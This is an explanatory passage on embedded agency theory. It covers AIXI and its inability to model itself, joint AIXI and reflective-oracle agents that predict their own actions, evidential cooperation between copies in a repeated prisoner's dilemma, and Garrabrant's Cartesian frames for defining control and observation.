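$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

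The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly these observations and rewards when run on a universal computer U with these actions as input. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight and simple worlds count for more. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment might return and maximizes over the action at every future step.

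The actions appear in the last sum only as inputs. No program gains weight by predicting them, so AIXI never treats its own behaviour as evidence about which world it is in. It also plans as if it will always be able to pick the best action later. It could learn that low rewards follow when it drops a certain computer, but it can't represent the possibility that the computer runs AIXI's own program and that dropping it would change how AIXI chooses actions.

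AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is itself uncomputable, meaning no program can carry out its calculation. Its hypotheses therefore include no world that contains AIXI.

### Predicting actions and observations together

An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent *joint AIXI* and note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

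Joint AIXI treats its history as a single sequence in which actions alternate with percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives probabilities for the whole sequence and has a starting weight $w_i$. Write h for the history so far and ξ for the weighted average of all the hypotheses. If the agent considers action $a_t$, the probability of the next percept $e_t$ is

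$$\xi(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w_i(h a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi(h a_t)}.$$

The weight of a hypothesis now depends partly on how well it predicts the agent's actions, including the one the agent is considering. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

An invented example shows how this can mislead an agent about what it controls. A mouse can go to the square on its left or the one on its right, and it thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In one, both squares always contain cheese, and the mouse goes right with probability 0.9. In the other, there is never any cheese, and the mouse goes right with probability 0.1. Its direction doesn't affect whether it finds cheese in either world, and a mouse that reasoned like AIXI would expect cheese with probability 0.5 whichever way it went. A mouse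 that reasoned like joint AIXI would also treat its direction as evidence about which world it was in. It would expect cheese with probability 0.9 if it went right and 0.1 if it went left, so it would go right, as if its direction affected whether it found cheese.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can also miss a real effect. In their example, each action is 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward, so the agent fully controls its reward. For AIXI, this environment is one hypothesis with a fixed starting weight, so the probability that AIXI gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, that probability shrinks to zero for some sequence of actions, and however long that sequence runs, the agent never becomes permanently sure that the reward will match its action.

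No program could produce the sequence of actions in this proof. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this worst case because joint AIXI's choices don't come from any of its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those choices. They acknowledge that joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence, and that nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial remedy. Some hypotheses stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. Rescaling doesn't help the mouse in the invented example, because its probabilities already add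 up to 1.

### Including the agent among its own hypotheses

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also study agents that predict their own actions, but make sure that an agent's behaviour is among the things it can predict. Their agents have hypotheses about *universes*, which are complete rules for what the agent does and perceives, and may include other agents. The agent works out the expected results of each action conditional on taking it, and chooses the action with the best ones. It then updates its beliefs on both the action and the percept that follows. Meulemans and colleagues say that such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they lived in.

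They prove that the agent's predictions about itself and its surroundings almost surely become arbitrarily accurate if the true universe has a positive starting weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. The agent must also give every action a probability above zero, so that it never has to divide zero by zero when it considers an alternative action.

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe includes the agent. Adding the agent's policy to its list of hypotheses changes its predictions, which may change its best policy, and the new policy may not be on the list. Joint AIXI has the same difficulty because its behaviour is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

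A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids this circularity. The halting oracle in Slepnev's model answers questions about ordinary programs, while a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half, as the random answer requires.

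Meulemans and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of universes that includes every computable universe as well as universes containing agents that reason about the whole set. They also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. They prove that it exists and that its predictions become accurate in every universe that one of its programs can describe. A drawback of the reflective oracle is that it may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, which distorts the predictions. The inductor requires all agents to share the same starting weights and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

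Engineers could not build either device. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach and point out that a program can approximate a reflective oracle, but they note that the theory assumes unlimited computation. An agent of this kind doesn't have Emmy's problem of being too small to model her world.

### What self-prediction changes

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately use evidential reasoning. It lets agents cooperate with others that resemble them. It also fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and can't easily represent an intervention.

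Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts out believing that the other is an exact copy of it with probability α, and that otherwise the other's policy was drawn separately from the same list as its own.

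Let c be an agent's current probability that the other player is a copy, and let p be the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. Cooperating has an expected value of 2[c + (1 − c)p], and defecting has an expected value of 1 + 2(1 − c)p. The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate when c is above one half.

The two agents are copies, so they always act alike, and each round makes them more confident that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random from the list would have defected in every round so far. Two copies would have produced this record with probability m and two unrelated players with probability m², so the record multiplies the odds that they are copies by 1/m. Suppose that 5% of policies always defect. Of the rest, half cooperate from the first round on, a quarter from the second, an eighth from the third, and so on. If α is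 0.1, the agents should cooperate once m is below 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. After four rounds of defection m is about 0.109, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. If α is 0.04, m never falls far enough and they defect forever.

Such an agent's view of what it influences therefore depends on its starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. They prove that if an agent starts out believing that its policy carries no information about its environment, it behaves just like an ordinary agent that models only the environment.

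An agent can also predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and so about what it controls. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would bring disaster, and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies is a stable outcome under some beliefs that experience never contradicts. This result also holds for agents that don't predict themselves.

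Both of these theories assume a history in which the symbols the agent sets are already marked as actions. Wyeth and Hutter mention a more radical model, by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### A table of options

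Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, keeps the boundary between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways to describe the same world. A *Cartesian frame* is a table with one row for each option of the agent and one column for each option of the environment. Each cell contains the resulting world, which may be an entire history. In symbols, a frame consists of a set A of rows, a set E of columns, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair (a, e).

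Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk, gives the example of an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can *ensure* a fact if some row makes it true in every column, and can *prevent* a fact if some row makes it false in every column. The agent *controls* a fact if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the top row ensures that it does and the bottom row ensures that it doesn't. The agent doesn't control whether it rains, because each row contains a rainy world and a sunny one.

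The same four worlds also fit a table in which the rows and columns have changed places. The "agent" now picks the weather, and the environment decides about the umbrella, so the agent controls the rain but not the umbrella. A less fanciful division keeps the weather in the columns and changes the rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Match the weather** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Defy the weather** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

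This agent controls whether what it carries suits the weather, but not whether it carries an umbrella. An agent that sees the weather before it leaves home has all four rows and controls both. One could treat carrying the umbrella as its basic action and matching the weather as a more complicated policy, or the other way round. Garrabrant's theory gives no reason to prefer either description.

A frame also determines what its agent can observe. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that acts like the first when the fact is true and like the second when it is false. The agent with four rows observes the rain, and the agents with two rows don't. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one option. If an agent could both control and observe whether it carries its umbrella, it would have an option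 that leaves the umbrella behind exactly when it carries it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that the theorem may reflect an order in time, in which whatever an agent observes has to be settled before whatever it controls.

### Moving the boundary

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines operations that turn one frame into another. An agent can *commit* to some of its options, which deletes the rows for its other options, and a modeller can *assume* that some columns won't occur. *Externalising* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and *internalising* moves part of the environment into the agent. For example, if one person decides whether to bring an umbrella and another decides whether to bring coats, the two of them as a team control both decisions. Externalising the decision about coats leaves an agent that controls only the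 decision about the umbrella.

Frames help with counting agents that overlap, which ordinary game theory has no good way to represent. A company, its sales department and a personal assistant in that department can each be the agent in a different frame over the same worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues define exactly when one agent is a *subagent* of another, and prove that a modeller can always get from an agent to its subagent by a commitment followed by an externalisation.

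An agent's control depends on the list of worlds as much as on the boundary. Suppose the worlds record only whether the agent gets wet. The agent stays dry in any weather if it carries the umbrella, and gets wet only in rain if it doesn't. It can ensure that it stays dry but can't prevent it, so it controls nothing in this description. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. Every row contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. It regains control if the modeller assumes that no meteor strikes. A physical agent might break down before it acts, so its control will usually depend on similar assumptions.

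Frames can express part of the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the usual table, with "one box" and "two boxes" as rows and a full or empty opaque box as columns. In that table, the agent controls how many boxes it takes but not what is in them. The same four worlds also fit a table whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then leads to a full box in one column and an empty box in the other, so the agent still doesn't control the contents. If the predictor never errs, the modeller can delete the second column, and the agent then controls whether the box is full.

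The theory doesn't determine which of these tables to use. A table in which the rain is the agent is as valid as one in which the person is, much as the two sides of a Markov blanket are mathematically equivalent. The theory also assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, although Demski and Garrabrant's original puzzle was partly about what it means for Emmy to choose. It describes only what an agent could do, not what it does or should do, so behaviour alone can't confirm or refute a particular table.

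Frames don't yet include probabilities either, so the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work. Until then, control is all or nothing. A predictor who errs once in a million times leaves the agent with no more control over the opaque box than one who guesses. A mouse that slips once in a thousand runs has the same table as one that slips half the time, and neither controls where it ends up.
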